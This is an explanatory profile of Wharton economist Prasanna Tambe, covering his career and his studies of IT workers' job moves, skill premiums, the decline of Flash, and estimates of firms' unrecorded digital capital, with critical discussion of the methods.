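# Prasanna Tambe: his career and his research on technology workers, digital capital and AI

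## Who is Prasanna Tambe, and how did he come to study technology workers?

Prasanna (Sonny) Tambe is a professor of operations, information and decisions at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Wharton describes his subject as the economics of technology and labor in its faculty profile of him. He studies how firms get value from new technology and what happens to the workers whose skills it requires. Much of his evidence comes from online job sites and career platforms, where workers list their skills and past jobs and employers describe what they are looking for. He co-directs Wharton Human-AI Research, a center at the school, and since November 2025 he has worked part-time with OpenAI's economic research team.

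### From software to economics

Tambe earned a bachelor's degree in 1996 and a master's in 1997, both in electrical engineering and computer science, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He then spent six years in the software industry. His CV lists him as a software engineer at DSP Software Engineering from 1997 to 1999 and vice president of engineering at Intelligenx from 1999 to 2003 (Tambe, 2026). He then went to Wharton for a doctorate in managerial economics, which he finished in 2008.

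He has explained only briefly why he left industry. In an interview for Poets&Quants' *2020 Best Undergraduate Professors* (2020), he recalled having "a bunch of ideas" he wanted to pursue, and praised the freedom professors have to do so. If he were not a professor, he thought, he would probably be working on products in the tech industry, maybe something with robotics. He did not connect his interest in programmers to his own years as one in the interview.

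Tambe was studying technology workers by the time he wrote his dissertation, *Essays on technology, labor mobility, and organizations* (Tambe, 2008), which his CV lists as *Essays on Information Technology, Labor, and Organizations*. It covered the workers who build and run a firm's information technology (IT), such as programmers and systems analysts. One of its two essays examined offshoring, the transfer of work to other countries. Tambe estimated that when a firm offshored IT work, the risk of displacement for its average IT worker in the United States rose by about 1–2% each year. Programmers, whose work needs little face-to-face contact, ran a much higher risk than people in sales or project management. Displaced workers were also less likely to find a job at another firm that offshored, so they moved toward firms that did not. The other essay examined what IT workers carry with them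 when they change employers, a question he continued to study for years.

### The puzzle of the unequal computers

That second essay bears on why one firm can gain far more than another from buying much the same computers and software, a question that was already old when Tambe arrived at Wharton. Lorin Hitt, a Wharton professor and Tambe's most frequent co-author, has spent much of his career on it. In the Wharton School's *Lorin M. Hitt*, he describes his central subject as the relationship between IT and productivity, and the factors that affect what an IT investment is worth. Productivity here means how much a firm produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

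Hitt had come to the question from a similar background. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, he earned two degrees in electrical engineering at Brown University and then a doctorate in management at MIT. He and Tambe presented their first joint paper, on how one firm's IT investments benefit other firms, in 2006, while Tambe was still a student. Hitt is therefore the most likely person to have been Tambe's dissertation adviser, but this is unconfirmed because neither the library record nor Tambe's CV lists an adviser.

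Suppose a nursing home buys an electronic medical record system, software that replaces paper charts. The software is worth very little at first. Nurses and aides have to learn it, and somebody has to decide which notes an aide may enter without a nurse's approval, how the evening shift takes over from the day shift, and who deals with the alerts on the screen. For some months the home pays for all of this and may well get slower work in return. Economists use the term "complementary investment" for spending on the training, new processes and reorganization that a technology needs before it becomes productive.

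Complementary investment matters so much for computers because IT is a general purpose technology, which means that, like electricity, it is useful across most of the economy and keeps improving. A nursing home, bank or trucking company that buys a record system or a database has to adapt it to its own work, and adapt it again when a better version comes out, whereas a bottle-filling machine comes with its job more or less defined.

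Once the staff know the system and the new routines work, the nursing home has something that will go on being useful for years, although nobody can touch it and the home could hardly sell it. This is intangible capital: lasting productive assets without physical form, many of them missing from a firm's balance sheet. Accountants will usually record the home's computers as an asset. They book the hours of training as an expense of the year, like the heating bill. Anyone who compares two homes by their accounts will therefore see similar equipment and miss the thing that sets them apart. (Tambe, Hitt and two colleagues later tried to estimate how much of this unrecorded capital American firms hold.)

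Tambe and Hitt tested the idea in nursing homes. For a 2016 article, which the Wharton School summarizes in Hitt's profile, they combined a survey of about 304 homes in New York State with regulatory and financial records. In homes that adopted electronic medical records, productivity rose by about 1% and efficiency by 3%, but costs also rose by about 2.7%. The results were better where the home already encouraged its employees to work together, make decisions, offer suggestions and solve problems. Homes that scored one standard deviation above average on a scale of these practices saw no rise in cost from the new technology, and their productivity rose by 1.5% or more. Tambe and Hitt found no effect on the quality of care.

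A 2018 study by Ariel Avgar, Tambe and Hitt examined the months in which employees learn to use a new system. They matched technical support requests to a company that sold medical record systems with survey answers from 962 employees at 15 of its client nursing homes. Requests fell faster in homes that emphasized teamwork, training, communication, high staffing levels and discretion, meaning employees' freedom to decide how to do their work. For many frontline workers, discretion explained more of the learning than training did. If that is right, a firm's complementary investment has to include letting people try things out as well as paying for courses. The evidence is indirect, since staff who give up on a system also stop asking for support, and the sample of 15 homes is small.

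### Why a correlation across firms is not enough

Homes with the software could look more productive than homes without it even if the software did nothing, so the simpler approach of comparing the two groups would not have shown its effect. A home with a capable director probably buys software early, and also runs well for other reasons. Or the cause may run the other way, because a home that is doing well has money to spend on computers.

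This difficulty runs through the whole study of IT and productivity, since nobody hands out computer systems to firms by lot. A common remedy, though a partial one, is a statistical control called firm fixed effects. The researcher follows the same firms over several years and gives each firm its own constant in the equation:

*y*<sub>it</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> + *c*<sub>t</sub> + *b* · *x*<sub>it</sub> + *e*<sub>it</sub>

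Here *y*<sub>it</sub> is the productivity of firm *i* in year *t*, and *x*<sub>it</sub> is the firm's use of IT that year. *c*<sub>t</sub> covers whatever affected all firms equally that year, such as a recession, and *e*<sub>it</sub> is the variation left unexplained. The constant *a*<sub>i</sub> covers everything about the firm that doesn't change over the period, such as its location or a director who stays throughout. The researcher wants to know *b*, the gain in productivity that goes with more IT. If she subtracts each firm's average over all the years from its yearly figures, *a*<sub>i</sub> drops out, because the average of a constant is the constant itself. She is then comparing changes within each firm, so lasting differences between firms no longer affect the estimate of *b*.

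Tambe and Hitt's 2016 nursing home study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared the change in homes that adopted the software with the change in homes that did not. In an invented example, one home rises from 107 to 110 on a productivity index after buying the software, while a home without it rises from 99 to 100. The first home gained three points and the second gained one, so the estimated effect of the software is two points, not the ten-point gap between their final scores.

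The control doesn't account for anything that changes at the same time as the technology. If Home A hired a new director in the year it bought the software, those two points include her effect too. If it bought the software because business had begun to pick up, they also include the effect of that improvement.

Using firm fixed effects also has drawbacks. The way a firm organizes its work tends to change slowly, so if a home has trusted its aides for twenty years, the whole benefit is absorbed into the constant and none of it appears in *b*. This is a problem for a researcher who thinks organization is the key to the puzzle. Measurement errors also matter more. The number of IT workers in a firm may change little from one year to the next, so mistakes in counting them can make up a good part of the recorded change, and such mistakes usually pull the estimate toward zero. An estimate with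 firm fixed effects is therefore better evidence than a plain correlation, but it does not come from an experiment, and it can be too low as well as too high.

### The turn to workers, and the people who helped

To follow firms in this way, a researcher needs a yearly measure of each firm's IT, ideally for thousands of firms over many years. Firms seldom publish one, but the people they employ to build and run their systems leave records of where they have worked and what they can do. This is largely why Tambe, an economist of technology, studies the careers of programmers. His method of measuring IT labor from employment histories became the basis of much of his later work.

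He developed that work at New York University's Stern School of Business, where he became an assistant professor in July 2008 and an associate professor in May 2014. In 2012, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation granted $401,624 for a project on IT labor markets, with Tambe as the only principal investigator. NYU Stern's *Faculty Awards & Accolades* (2016) lists him as a recipient of the Sandra Slaughter Early Career Award, a prize for potential leaders of the next generation of scholars in information systems, the study of how organizations use computing.

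Tambe continued to study offshoring with Hitt. In their 2012 article *Now IT's Personal*, they combined new data on offshoring with data on individual IT workers to examine how firms' own centers abroad were changing the mix of skills the firms kept at home.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, turned the work more toward what firms do besides buying computers. He, Tambe and Hitt wrote a paper, first presented in 2008, on how firms' practices for gathering outside information affect their innovation and productivity. By 2011 the three were trying to estimate the price and quantity of the intangible capital that goes with IT. The latest version of that project was still being revised in April 2026.

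By then it had a fourth author, Daniel Rock. Tambe had served on Rock's dissertation committee at MIT, and Rock joined the University of Pennsylvania as an assistant professor in 2019. His arrival connected the older question about computers to AI. The group's conference paper that year was called *AI and Intangible Capital*, and Rock and Tambe have since worked together on the capital that firms need to use deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

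Peter Cappelli, a professor of management at Wharton, studies employment and human resources. His papers with Tambe focus more on hiring and pay than on the output of firms. In 2013 they presented a study of job boards and reservation wages (the lowest pay a worker will accept). They later wrote about programmers' wages with Xuan Ye, whose doctorate Tambe supervised, and about AI in human resources with Valery Yakubovich.

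### Back to Wharton, and to AI

Tambe returned to Wharton as an associate professor in July 2017 and became a full professor in May 2025. AI was taking up a growing share of his time before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the spring of 2020 he taught a course called "AI, Data, and Society", and in September 2021 he became faculty co-director of the school's AI research center. The center is now called Wharton Human-AI Research, though his January 2025 CV still listed it as "AI at Wharton". The Sloan Foundation funded his work on AI too, with a $249,708 grant in 2024 for research on its spread and impact. Tambe was one of the principal investigators.

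Tambe started at OpenAI in November 2025. He calls himself a visiting member of the economic research staff, and OpenAI lists him as an "Economist in Residence". Its program brings economists onto the team part-time to lead their own work and contribute to the company's research. The position is paid, and payment of this kind is at issue in a dispute over an OpenAI study of AI at work.

He appears to still hold the role. OpenAI names him on the same web page as the first group of researchers in its Economic Research Exchange, a program for outside scholars. OpenAI (2026) announced the program in June 2026 and added a link to the group on August 5, so he was probably still in the post late that summer. He was also still at Wharton in October 2026, when the Knowledge at Wharton podcast episode *Why AI Is Forcing Companies to Rethink How Work Gets Done* (2026) introduced him as a professor at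 the school.

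## What do the careers of technology workers reveal about skills and productivity?

Tambe measures what a firm invests in IT by counting the people it employs to do IT work. He starts with a large set of employment histories, often from a job-search website where people post résumés. Each history lists employers, job titles and dates. He first reconciles the different ways people write the same company's name, then uses the job titles to identify IT workers. He counts database administrators, for example, but not accountants who use databases. Someone who was a systems analyst at an insurer from 1998 to 2003 adds one to that insurer's IT labor in each of those years. He adds up everyone in the data this way to get a yearly count for each firm.

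The raw counts are far too low because most people never post a résumé on any one site, and those who do are not typical. In an invented example, a firm reports 10,000 employees, and the database includes 500 of them, 40 of whom work in IT. Since the database includes one in 20 employees, multiplying 40 by 20 would give an estimate of 800 IT workers. But if, according to official statistics, the site covers IT workers twice as well as the whole workforce, the right multiplier is 10, and the estimate is 400. Estimates for early years are the least reliable because people who retired before the site existed are not on it.

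The corrected count can then go into a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to what it uses:

log *Y*<sub>it</sub> = α log *K*<sub>it</sub> + β log *L*<sub>it</sub> + γ log *T*<sub>it</sub> + *e*<sub>it</sub>

*Y* is the output of firm *i* in year *t*, *K* is its ordinary capital, *L* is its other labor, *T* is its IT labor, and *e* is whatever remains unexplained. Economists call γ the output elasticity of IT. If γ were 0.05, a firm with 10% more IT labor would produce about 0.5% more, other things equal.

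Surveys that count a firm's computers leave out the software its own programmers write. The counts are also hard to compare over time, because a computer bought in 2005 did far more than one bought for the same money in 1995. Surveys also cover only the firms that agree to answer. Résumés provide data on firms that no survey covered and on years when nobody was running one.

In a count of IT workers, a firm that hands its data center to a contractor will seem to have cut its IT investment, though it may be spending more than before. American data also leave out programmers at foreign subsidiaries. And a headcount doesn't distinguish a brilliant engineer from a mediocre one.

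Tambe and Hitt (2012), in *The Productivity of Information Technology Investments*, used a panel of this kind to test how much the usual estimates of IT returns are inflated because firms that are already doing well spend more on IT. They used the generalized method of moments, which in this setting typically predicts a firm's current IT from its past choices, so that this year's luck has less influence on the estimate. The resulting estimates were only about 10% lower than the unadjusted ones. They also found substantially lower returns to IT in midsize firms than in the Fortune 500, and their productivity results held when they controlled for outsourcing and the quality of IT labor.

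That eases the concern about luck more than the concern about management. A well-run firm was probably well run five years ago too, so its past choices reflect the same advantage as its present ones. A method that relies on past choices therefore can't fully separate the effect of a firm's choices from the effect of good management.

### What a programmer takes along

Employment histories also show where people go next, which no count of computers could. Consider a programmer who has spent three years connecting a retailer's stock records to its suppliers. Along the way the retailer paid for two designs that failed. When a rival hires her, it gets someone who knows which designs to avoid, and it doesn't pay for the failures. This is a spillover, a benefit that one firm gets from another firm's investment without paying for it. (If the rival had to raise her salary by everything she knows,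 the benefit would be hers and not the rival's.)

In *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth*, Tambe and Hitt (2013) tested whether this happens on a scale that matters. They used an online résumé database that, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, covers the job histories of several hundred thousand IT workers, up to a sixth of the American IT workforce, over about 20 years.

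The test measures both a firm's own IT investment and that of the firms it hires IT workers from. Suppose a firm hires three-quarters of its new IT staff from a bank where IT workers are 8% of employees, and the rest from a retailer where they are 4%. The average IT intensity of the firms it hires from is then 7%. If two firms invest equally in their own IT and the one that hires from more IT-intensive employers grows more productive, the difference may be due to what the new staff brought with them.

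Tambe and Hitt estimated that spillovers through this channel had contributed 20–30% as much to productivity growth as firms' own IT investments. So if a firm's own IT added one percentage point to its productivity growth, other firms' IT added a further 0.2 to 0.3 points through the people it hired. They also found that job moves within a region accounted for most of the benefit of being near IT-intensive firms. In an earlier conference paper, *Job Hopping, Knowledge Spillovers, and Regional Returns to Information Technology Investments* (2010), they had found that when the outside pool was one standard deviation larger, the output elasticity of a firm's own IT was about 20% higher.

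Tambe and Hitt found the effect only for IT workers, which is their best evidence that it doesn't simply reflect good firms attracting good workers. A growing company can hire from the most advanced employers in its field, and might have grown without those hires. But if the flows merely connected firms that were alike or all doing well, the movement of staff in other occupations should have shown the same pattern. Wu, Jin and Hitt (2018), in *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?*, later found a similar contrast. Firms that hired IT workers from a structurally diverse network of employers were more productive, while diversity in their other hiring brought little benefit.

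Tambe also looked for a case in which workers changed jobs for reasons that had little to do with the firms that hired them. *Inter-Industry IT Spillovers After the Dot-Com Bust* (Tambe 2012) uses the layoffs that followed the collapse of internet companies around 2000. The layoffs were sudden and concentrated in certain places, so they changed the local supply of people with e-commerce experience without any planning by nearby banks or retailers. He argued that the know-how these people took to other industries helps explain the productivity growth of the following years.

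None of this rules out a narrower kind of selection, in which IT-intensive firms hire abler programmers to begin with and the next employer gains from their ability rather than from what they learned. Résumés don't show how much of the gain comes from each. I suspect that both contribute, and that the 20–30% is better read as the value of hiring from advanced firms than as a measure of knowledge alone.

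### Hadoop, and the people who could run it

If workers take their know-how with them when they move, a new technology should pay off sooner in places where many people already know how to use it. Tambe tested this on Hadoop, free software for storing and processing very large data sets across many ordinary computers. Around 2010, few people could operate it, and universities had barely begun to teach it. In *Why It Pays to Be Where the IT Talent Already Is*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he gives the example of Sears Holdings, an American retailer that adopted Hadoop early but was held up at first by a shortage of people who knew it.

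Job titles are too coarse for a question like this, since a "software engineer" may or may not know Hadoop. Tambe (2014), in *Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value*, therefore used the skills that members of the career network LinkedIn list on their profiles. He counted each firm's employees with skills such as Hadoop, MapReduce and Apache Pig, and treated the count as a measure of its investment in big data. (He later used LinkedIn records from 1987 to 2016 to estimate digital capital.)

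From 2006 to 2011, Hadoop investment was associated with 3% faster productivity growth, but only for firms that had significant data assets and were in labor markets where other firms' similar investments helped train a local pool of specialists. In other labor markets, even firms with plenty of data struggled to find people to process it.

But early users of Hadoop were not a random sample. Many firms with huge data sets and skilled workers nearby were presumably in thriving technology regions, where they might have grown quickly with any software. Tambe found that the benefit of a concentrated labor market was smaller for databases that use SQL, an older query language that programmers everywhere know, whereas a generally prosperous location should have helped both kinds of investment. The most ambitious firms in those regions may still have adopted Hadoop first, and the comparison with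 SQL does not rule that out.

### Do engineers pay to learn?

The studies of spillovers raise the question of why a firm would let its programmers learn the newest system if they can take the skill to a competitor. One answer is that the programmers accept lower wages than they could earn elsewhere in exchange for the chance to learn it.

Tambe, Ye and Cappelli tested for this discount in *Paying to Program?* (2019; journal version 2020). They combined data from a large American jobs board with reviews from Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Chance to Work with Emerging IT Helps Firms Recruit* (2019). The paper's online appendix describes how they searched résumés for the programming languages and software that people had used in each job.

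The jobs board recorded each worker's current wage and target wage, the salary that would persuade her to leave. If two programmers each earn $100,000, and one would leave for $105,000 while the other holds out for $108,000, the second probably gets something from her job besides the money. Tambe and his co-authors compared the gap between current and target wages for workers who did and did not use emerging systems. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, reports that the sample included more than 50,000 IT workers and that workers accepted 2–4% less pay to use these systems, or $2,000 to $4,000 a year on a salary of $100,000.

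The results in *Who Pays for Technical Skills?*, an earlier version of the paper, held after controlling for equity and on-the-job perks, which firms with new systems might also offer. Tambe and colleagues also found that the value workers got from the skills was concentrated among younger people at employers that encouraged learning, and that the effects were stronger where workers with newer skills had more outside options. If programmers simply enjoyed using new tools, the effects would not be expected to depend on their outside options.

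A harder objection is that a programmer who already knows a fashionable system may set a higher target wage because she expects other firms to offer more, not because she would miss her present job. That would also widen the gap. The skill is valuable elsewhere in both cases, but she has knowingly accepted lower pay to acquire it only in the case where she would miss her job.

### The Flash developers

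If part of a programmer's reward is the future value of what she learns, she can lose that part suddenly. Adobe Flash, which took months or years to learn well, was once a common way to build games, advertisements and other interactive material for the web. On April 29, 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced in an open letter that the company was ending support for Flash on the iPhone and iPad. On one large online market where employers hire freelancers by the project, openings for Flash work fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015.

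Horton and Tambe (2020), in a draft of *The Death of a Technical Skill*, followed the freelancers on that site. They matched 1,397 people who had done Flash work before the announcement with 1,342 who had not but had similar experience, earnings and job-search activity. They compared the two groups by difference-in-differences, as in the nursing home study. The site logged hours with a digital punch clock, so its records of hours and pay were unusually exact.

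The average hourly wage of the Flash group did not fall relative to the others, and the number of applicants per job stayed roughly constant. But the number of people doing the work fell, as newcomers stayed away and many specialists left. This happened so quickly that those who remained active in Flash worked nearly 60 hours a month on it, up from about 40.

Horton and Tambe explain this with a small model. A worker has a two-period career. In a skill she is still learning, she produces a fraction *p* of what an experienced worker produces, and she values next period's income at a fraction *d* of today's. She can begin in the dying skill, with wage *w*<sub>A</sub>, and start again as a novice elsewhere in the second period. Or she can begin in a healthy skill, with wage *w*<sub>B</sub>, and be experienced by then. She is indifferent when

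*p* *w*<sub>A</sub> + *d* *p* *w*<sub>B</sub> = *p* *w*<sub>B</sub> + *d* *w*<sub>B</sub>

which rearranges to

*w*<sub>A</sub> / *w*<sub>B</sub> = 1 + *d* (1 − *p*) / *p*

With *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.9, the dying skill has to pay 22.5% more than the healthy one as long as employers still need some newcomers, because it has no future. If demand falls so far that employers need no newcomers, the wage falls to the lowest that experienced workers will accept to stay, which is *p* times the healthy wage, or 20% below it. Flat wages and some continued entry suggest that the Flash market was closer to the first case.

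Freelancers' individual choices fit this account. Younger freelancers asked for more money for Flash projects than for other projects, while the oldest asked for nearly the same for both. In a 2017 survey of 186 former Flash developers, respondents said they cut their bids by about 40% on average when they were new to a skill. They rated learning on the job and online forums as the most important ways to learn a skill, and classrooms as the least important. The version published in 2025 describes the expected value of new skills as a form of nonwage compensation, which fell suddenly even though wages did not.

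In the draft, the Flash group's average hourly pay held steady, but its hours fell by an estimated 10% or so, and by about 20% for someone who had worked only in Flash, although some versions of these estimates were imprecise. The third of workers who had been out of school longest lost both wages and hours. Developers who knew HTML5, a successor to Flash, gained hours, while those whose other skills were mostly in Adobe products lost them. About 30% of the survey's respondents also said that their Flash wages had fallen significantly, which seems at odds with the flat average.

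MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy contrasts the Flash developers' modest wage losses with the earnings losses of around 15% or more that earlier research found after mass layoffs and plant closings. But earnings depend on hours worked as well as hourly pay, so the comparison may make the developers look better off than they were.

Horton and Tambe followed the same people over time and found no sign that the Flash group left the site at a higher rate. This counts against the possibility that the wage looked flat only because weaker developers had left. Horton and Tambe could not see what anyone earned elsewhere.

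Horton and Tambe (2025) conclude in *The death of a technical skill* that employers can't escape a labor shortage by sticking with old technology, because workers avoid it unless the pay is much better. They suggest that older workers may be a good match for old technology, since they have less reason to care about a skill's distant future.

The Flash case is a doubtful guide to skills that AI may displace. Horton and Tambe stress that Flash developers had many related skills within reach and could change employers easily. Their model also assumes that the market these workers move into is so large that their arrival doesn't lower wages there. That assumption was reasonable when Flash declined while the rest of web development grew, but it is much less reasonable if AI reduces demand for many neighboring skills at once. Firms that still needed Flash also had to find someone who knew it, so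 wages held up as the supply of specialists shrank. A firm that can give the task to an AI system has less reason to pay more when specialists are scarce.

Early evidence from freelance markets is mixed. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that after the launch of ChatGPT, the volume of work and earnings fell in translation but rose in web development. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) found that in categories more exposed to AI, employers' extra demand for workers with strong education, experience and skills declined, and demand shifted toward cheaper workers. The Flash developers who did best had relied on other skills that employers still valued, the kind of advantage that shrank in Siddiq and Zhang's data.

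## How much of a firm's value lies in digital capital that its accounts do not show?

In *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, Tambe, Hitt, Daniel Rock and Erik Brynjolfsson (2020) tried to estimate how much digital capital American firms own. They use the term for assets that complement a firm's recorded hardware and software but do not appear on its balance sheet. These include training for a new system, workers' knowledge of the firm's own technology and processes that the firm has redesigned around its IT. A programmer who changes jobs takes her skills with her, but the firm keeps the systems she built, the colleagues she trained and the routines that grew up around her work.

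Such things can cost far more than the computers. In slides on the OECD's website, Rock gives the example of enterprise resource planning software, which typically runs a company's orders, inventory and accounts on one system. A firm can spend $10 million on the hardware and software and another $100 million on reorganizing its work.

The definition of digital capital leaves out brands and intellectual property. It also excludes general skills and education, because these belong to the worker. But the method picks up any unrecorded asset that firms with more IT workers tend to have. If companies with famous brands employ more programmers, the estimate includes part of the value of those brands.

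### Price and quantity

The value of digital capital is its price times its quantity, and only the quantity adds to what a firm can produce. A higher price makes shareholders richer but does not increase the firm's capacity. Similarly, a warehouse may rise in value from $10 million to $12 million in a year because property prices have gone up, but it holds no more boxes than before.

Unlike warehouses, whose rents and sale prices anyone can look up, digital capital such as shift routines and half-customized software isn't traded, so it has no visible price. Tambe and colleagues inferred its price and quantity together from the stock market, using a method that the economist Robert Hall had published in 2001 and applied to the whole economy. As far as they knew, nobody had used it on individual firms.

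The method needs two equations. The first is the definition of Tobin's q, the market value of an asset divided by the cost of replacing it:

*V* = *q* *K*

Here *V* is the market value of a firm's digital capital, *K* is the quantity it has now, and *q* serves as the price. The second equation comes from adjustment costs, the costs of putting new capital to work beyond its purchase price:

*q* − 1 = *a* (*K* − *K*<sub>0</sub>) / *K*<sub>0</sub>

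*K*<sub>0</sub> is last year's quantity, so the fraction on the right is the year's growth. If a dollar's worth of capital is worth $1.20 once installed, a firm gains by adding more until installing the next dollar's worth costs 20 cents. Installation costs more per unit when a firm grows faster, because retraining everybody at once disrupts more work than retraining one department at a time. The parameter *a* sets how steeply that cost rises with growth.

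The split between *K* and *q* depends on the assumed adjustment cost, *a*. Suppose a firm had 100 units of digital capital last year and the market now values its digital capital at 132. If *a* is 2, the only positive solution is *K* = 110 and *q* = 1.2, because the growth of 10% times 2 gives the 0.2 by which *q* exceeds 1, and 110 times 1.2 is 132. If *a* is 10, the same market value gives a *K* of about 102.8 and a *q* of about 1.28, which means the firm has built fewer than three new units of capital instead of ten.

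This year's *K* then becomes next year's *K*<sub>0</sub>. Tambe and colleagues set the first *K*<sub>0</sub> to zero. An error in the starting amount matters less as the years pass. In the example with *a* = 2, starting with 50 units instead of the correct 100 would give 71 instead of 110 in the first year. If the market value stayed at 132, the next year's figures would be 89 and 117. They also tried several other starting amounts, including 20% and 40% of each firm's physical capital, and the later estimates changed little.

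The effect of the choice of *a* does not fade in the same way. They describe *a* as a parameter they estimated for each firm, but their main series of quantities uses *a* = 3, which they compared with 1.5 and 6. Changing the value moved the estimated quantities up or down without changing their general path, as the equations imply. If digital capital grew by 5% every year, *q* would settle at 1.075 with *a* = 1.5 and at 1.3 with *a* = 6, so using 1.5 would give about 21% more capital in every year than using 6. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than any particular amount.

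### What a dollar of IT labor goes with

The remaining problem is *V*, since the stock market prices whole firms and not their digital capital. Tambe and colleagues counted each firm's IT workers from LinkedIn employment histories, using corrections for uneven coverage like those in Tambe's earlier work. They needed a long series because the calculation runs from year to year, and older surveys of firms' computers were too short and inconsistent. One panel has the 277 firms present throughout 1987–2016. The wider one has 5,215 firms, including those that entered or left during the period.

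They then compared firms to estimate how market value varies with each kind of asset. In the wider panel, each dollar of physical capital was associated with about $1.50 of market value, and each dollar of other recorded assets with about $1. Each dollar of yearly spending on IT labor was associated with about $14. That estimate fell to about $9 with firm fixed effects, so roughly a third of the $14 reflects lasting differences between firms that employ many IT workers and firms that employ few.

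Tambe and colleagues read the $14 as a sign of other assets that firms with many programmers tend to have. It doesn't mean that hiring a programmer for $100,000 makes a firm $1.4 million more valuable. Shareholders don't own the programmer, and her salary is a yearly cost, whereas market value reflects what the firm has accumulated over many years. The $9 estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about $3 to $16. Both figures assume that an IT worker costs $100,000 a year. At $150,000, the $14 would become about $9.40.

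These numbers allow a rough estimate of digital capital's share of a firm's value. In 2005 the average firm in the smaller panel had about 3,200 IT workers and a market value of $35 billion. At the panel's estimate without firm fixed effects, $9.10 per dollar of IT labor, that firm's digital capital would be worth about $2.9 billion, or 8% of its market value.

Tambe and colleagues repeated the estimate for each year, using data from that year and the years just before and after it. The value of the average firm's digital capital rose to about $5 billion at the height of the dot-com boom, fell by about half after the bust, and began to rise again after the recession of 2008–2009. Much of the swing around 2000 came from changes in the price of that capital. During the later rise the price stayed close to 1, so they attribute that rise to growth in quantity. They conclude that the high market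 values of digitally intensive firms in those years reflected real productive capacity.

That conclusion depends heavily on the second equation, which allows a high price only when capital is growing fast. Anything that raises market value slowly for many years will therefore appear mostly as an increase in the quantity of capital, even if the firm has built none.

The regression is also limited because it yields one IT coefficient for all firms in each period. Multiplying that coefficient by a firm's number of IT workers gives the value of its digital capital, so two firms with the same number of IT workers get the same value, even if one reorganized its work well and the other badly. This makes the estimates better for describing the average firm over time than for ranking individual firms, although economists want to measure this capital in large part because firms differ in how well they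 reorganize.

### A quarter of what?

By 2016, the 277 long-lived firms had about one unit of digital capital for every four of measured physical capital, meaning property, plant and equipment. The abstract describes digital capital as at least 25% of firms' assets, the introduction as 20–25% of physical capital, and the conclusion as about 25% of the total capital stock, but all three figures are based on the comparison with physical capital.

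Digital capital looks much smaller when compared with all of a firm's recorded assets than with its physical capital alone. In 2005 the average firm in this panel had $6.2 billion in physical capital and $14.9 billion in other recorded assets, such as cash, inventories and money that customers owed it. If those proportions still held in 2016, digital capital equal to a quarter of physical capital would equal about 7% of all recorded assets.

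On the other hand, the 277 firms are mostly old and established. They do not include Google, Facebook or Amazon, which did not exist in 1987, so Tambe and colleagues reasonably call the comparison conservative. Counting IT workers also lowers the estimate because it misses work that firms contract out.

### The top tenth

Most of the growth in digital capital was in the most valuable tenth of firms, which Tambe and colleagues call superstars. In the panel of 277 firms, the less valuable half accumulated essentially none. Luohan Academy's *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (2021), which recaps a seminar where Brynjolfsson presented the work, adds that the top tenth held about 2.5 times as much digital capital as the next tenth.

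Part of this follows from how they grouped the firms. They ranked them by market value in the final year, so the top group is made up of firms that ended up doing well. Looking back over the earlier years, that group will seem to pull steadily away from the rest.

Their other measures don't have this problem. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all firms hold equal amounts and approaches 1 when a single firm holds everything, rose faster for digital capital than for physical capital or other assets. Digital capital per employee also became more concentrated after 2000, but this levelled off after 2008. Since then, total digital capital has become more concentrated mainly because the firms with the most of it have themselves grown. Most of the increase in concentration occurred within one broad group of industries, made up of information, finance, insurance, real estate and professional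 services. Manufacturing, trade and transport, and construction and utilities showed no significant change. The evidence for a growing divide is therefore fairly good for the information and finance group but weak for the rest of the economy.

### When does it pay off?

If digital capital is real, firms with more of it should produce more. To test this, Tambe and colleagues added digital capital to a production function alongside labor, ordinary capital and IT capital. Their data on IT capital were usable only up to about 2000. Over that period, 10% more digital capital was associated with about 0.3% more value added (the value of a firm's output minus its materials). For 1997–2000 alone the figure was about 0.9%, but that estimate was no longer statistically significant when they compared firms within narrower industries.

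According to the abstract and introduction, digital capital predicts productivity best about three years ahead. That would fit the example of the nursing home that pays for training now and benefits later. It would also fit the "productivity J-curve" that Brynjolfsson discussed at the seminar, in which measured productivity dips while firms spend on unrecorded capital, then rises when they start to use it.

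The evidence for a three-year delay is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the discussion of the results, the relationship peaks at two years, with a coefficient of 0.024. In the accompanying table, the coefficient is highest in the same year, at 0.019, and falls to 0.013 after one year and 0.010 after two and three. The version Brookings published in 2021 still gives the delay as three years in one place and two in another.

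A separate test gives better evidence of some delay. Tambe and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.005 when they compared changes over one year and 0.026 when they compared changes over ten years. But errors in counting IT workers could produce the same pattern, since they distort short-term changes the most. The benefits seem to take years to appear in full, though it is safer not to say how many.

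### Can share prices measure what a firm has built?

The method assumes competitive markets, where a firm can't be worth much more than its assets cost for long, because a rival could pay that cost and copy them. A firm with few rivals can stay worth more. In the earlier example, suppose that 22 of the 132 came from profits that the firm earned only because its customers had no alternative. With *a* = 2, the remaining 110 would imply a *K* of about 103, not 110, so the method would have counted market power as about seven units of digital capital.

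This matters most for the superstar firms, where economists most often suspect market power. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang used US Census Bureau data and found that increases in IT intensity are associated with larger firms and more concentrated industries. They consider the effect likely to be causal. A concentrated industry can still be competitive if the largest firms are the most efficient. But if IT helps firms dominate their markets, some of the resulting profit will vary with the number of IT workers and be mistaken for digital capital.

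Another assumption is constant returns to scale, which means that a firm that doubles all its inputs doubles its output. A firm's market value gives only the average value of its capital, while the second equation concerns the value of the next unit, and constant returns help to make the two equal. Software fits this assumption poorly because a company can write a program once and serve a million more customers at little extra cost. Tambe and colleagues name economies of scale and network effects as reasons why digital investment matters for superstar firms, so their explanation of these firms is in tension with the assumption they use to measure them.

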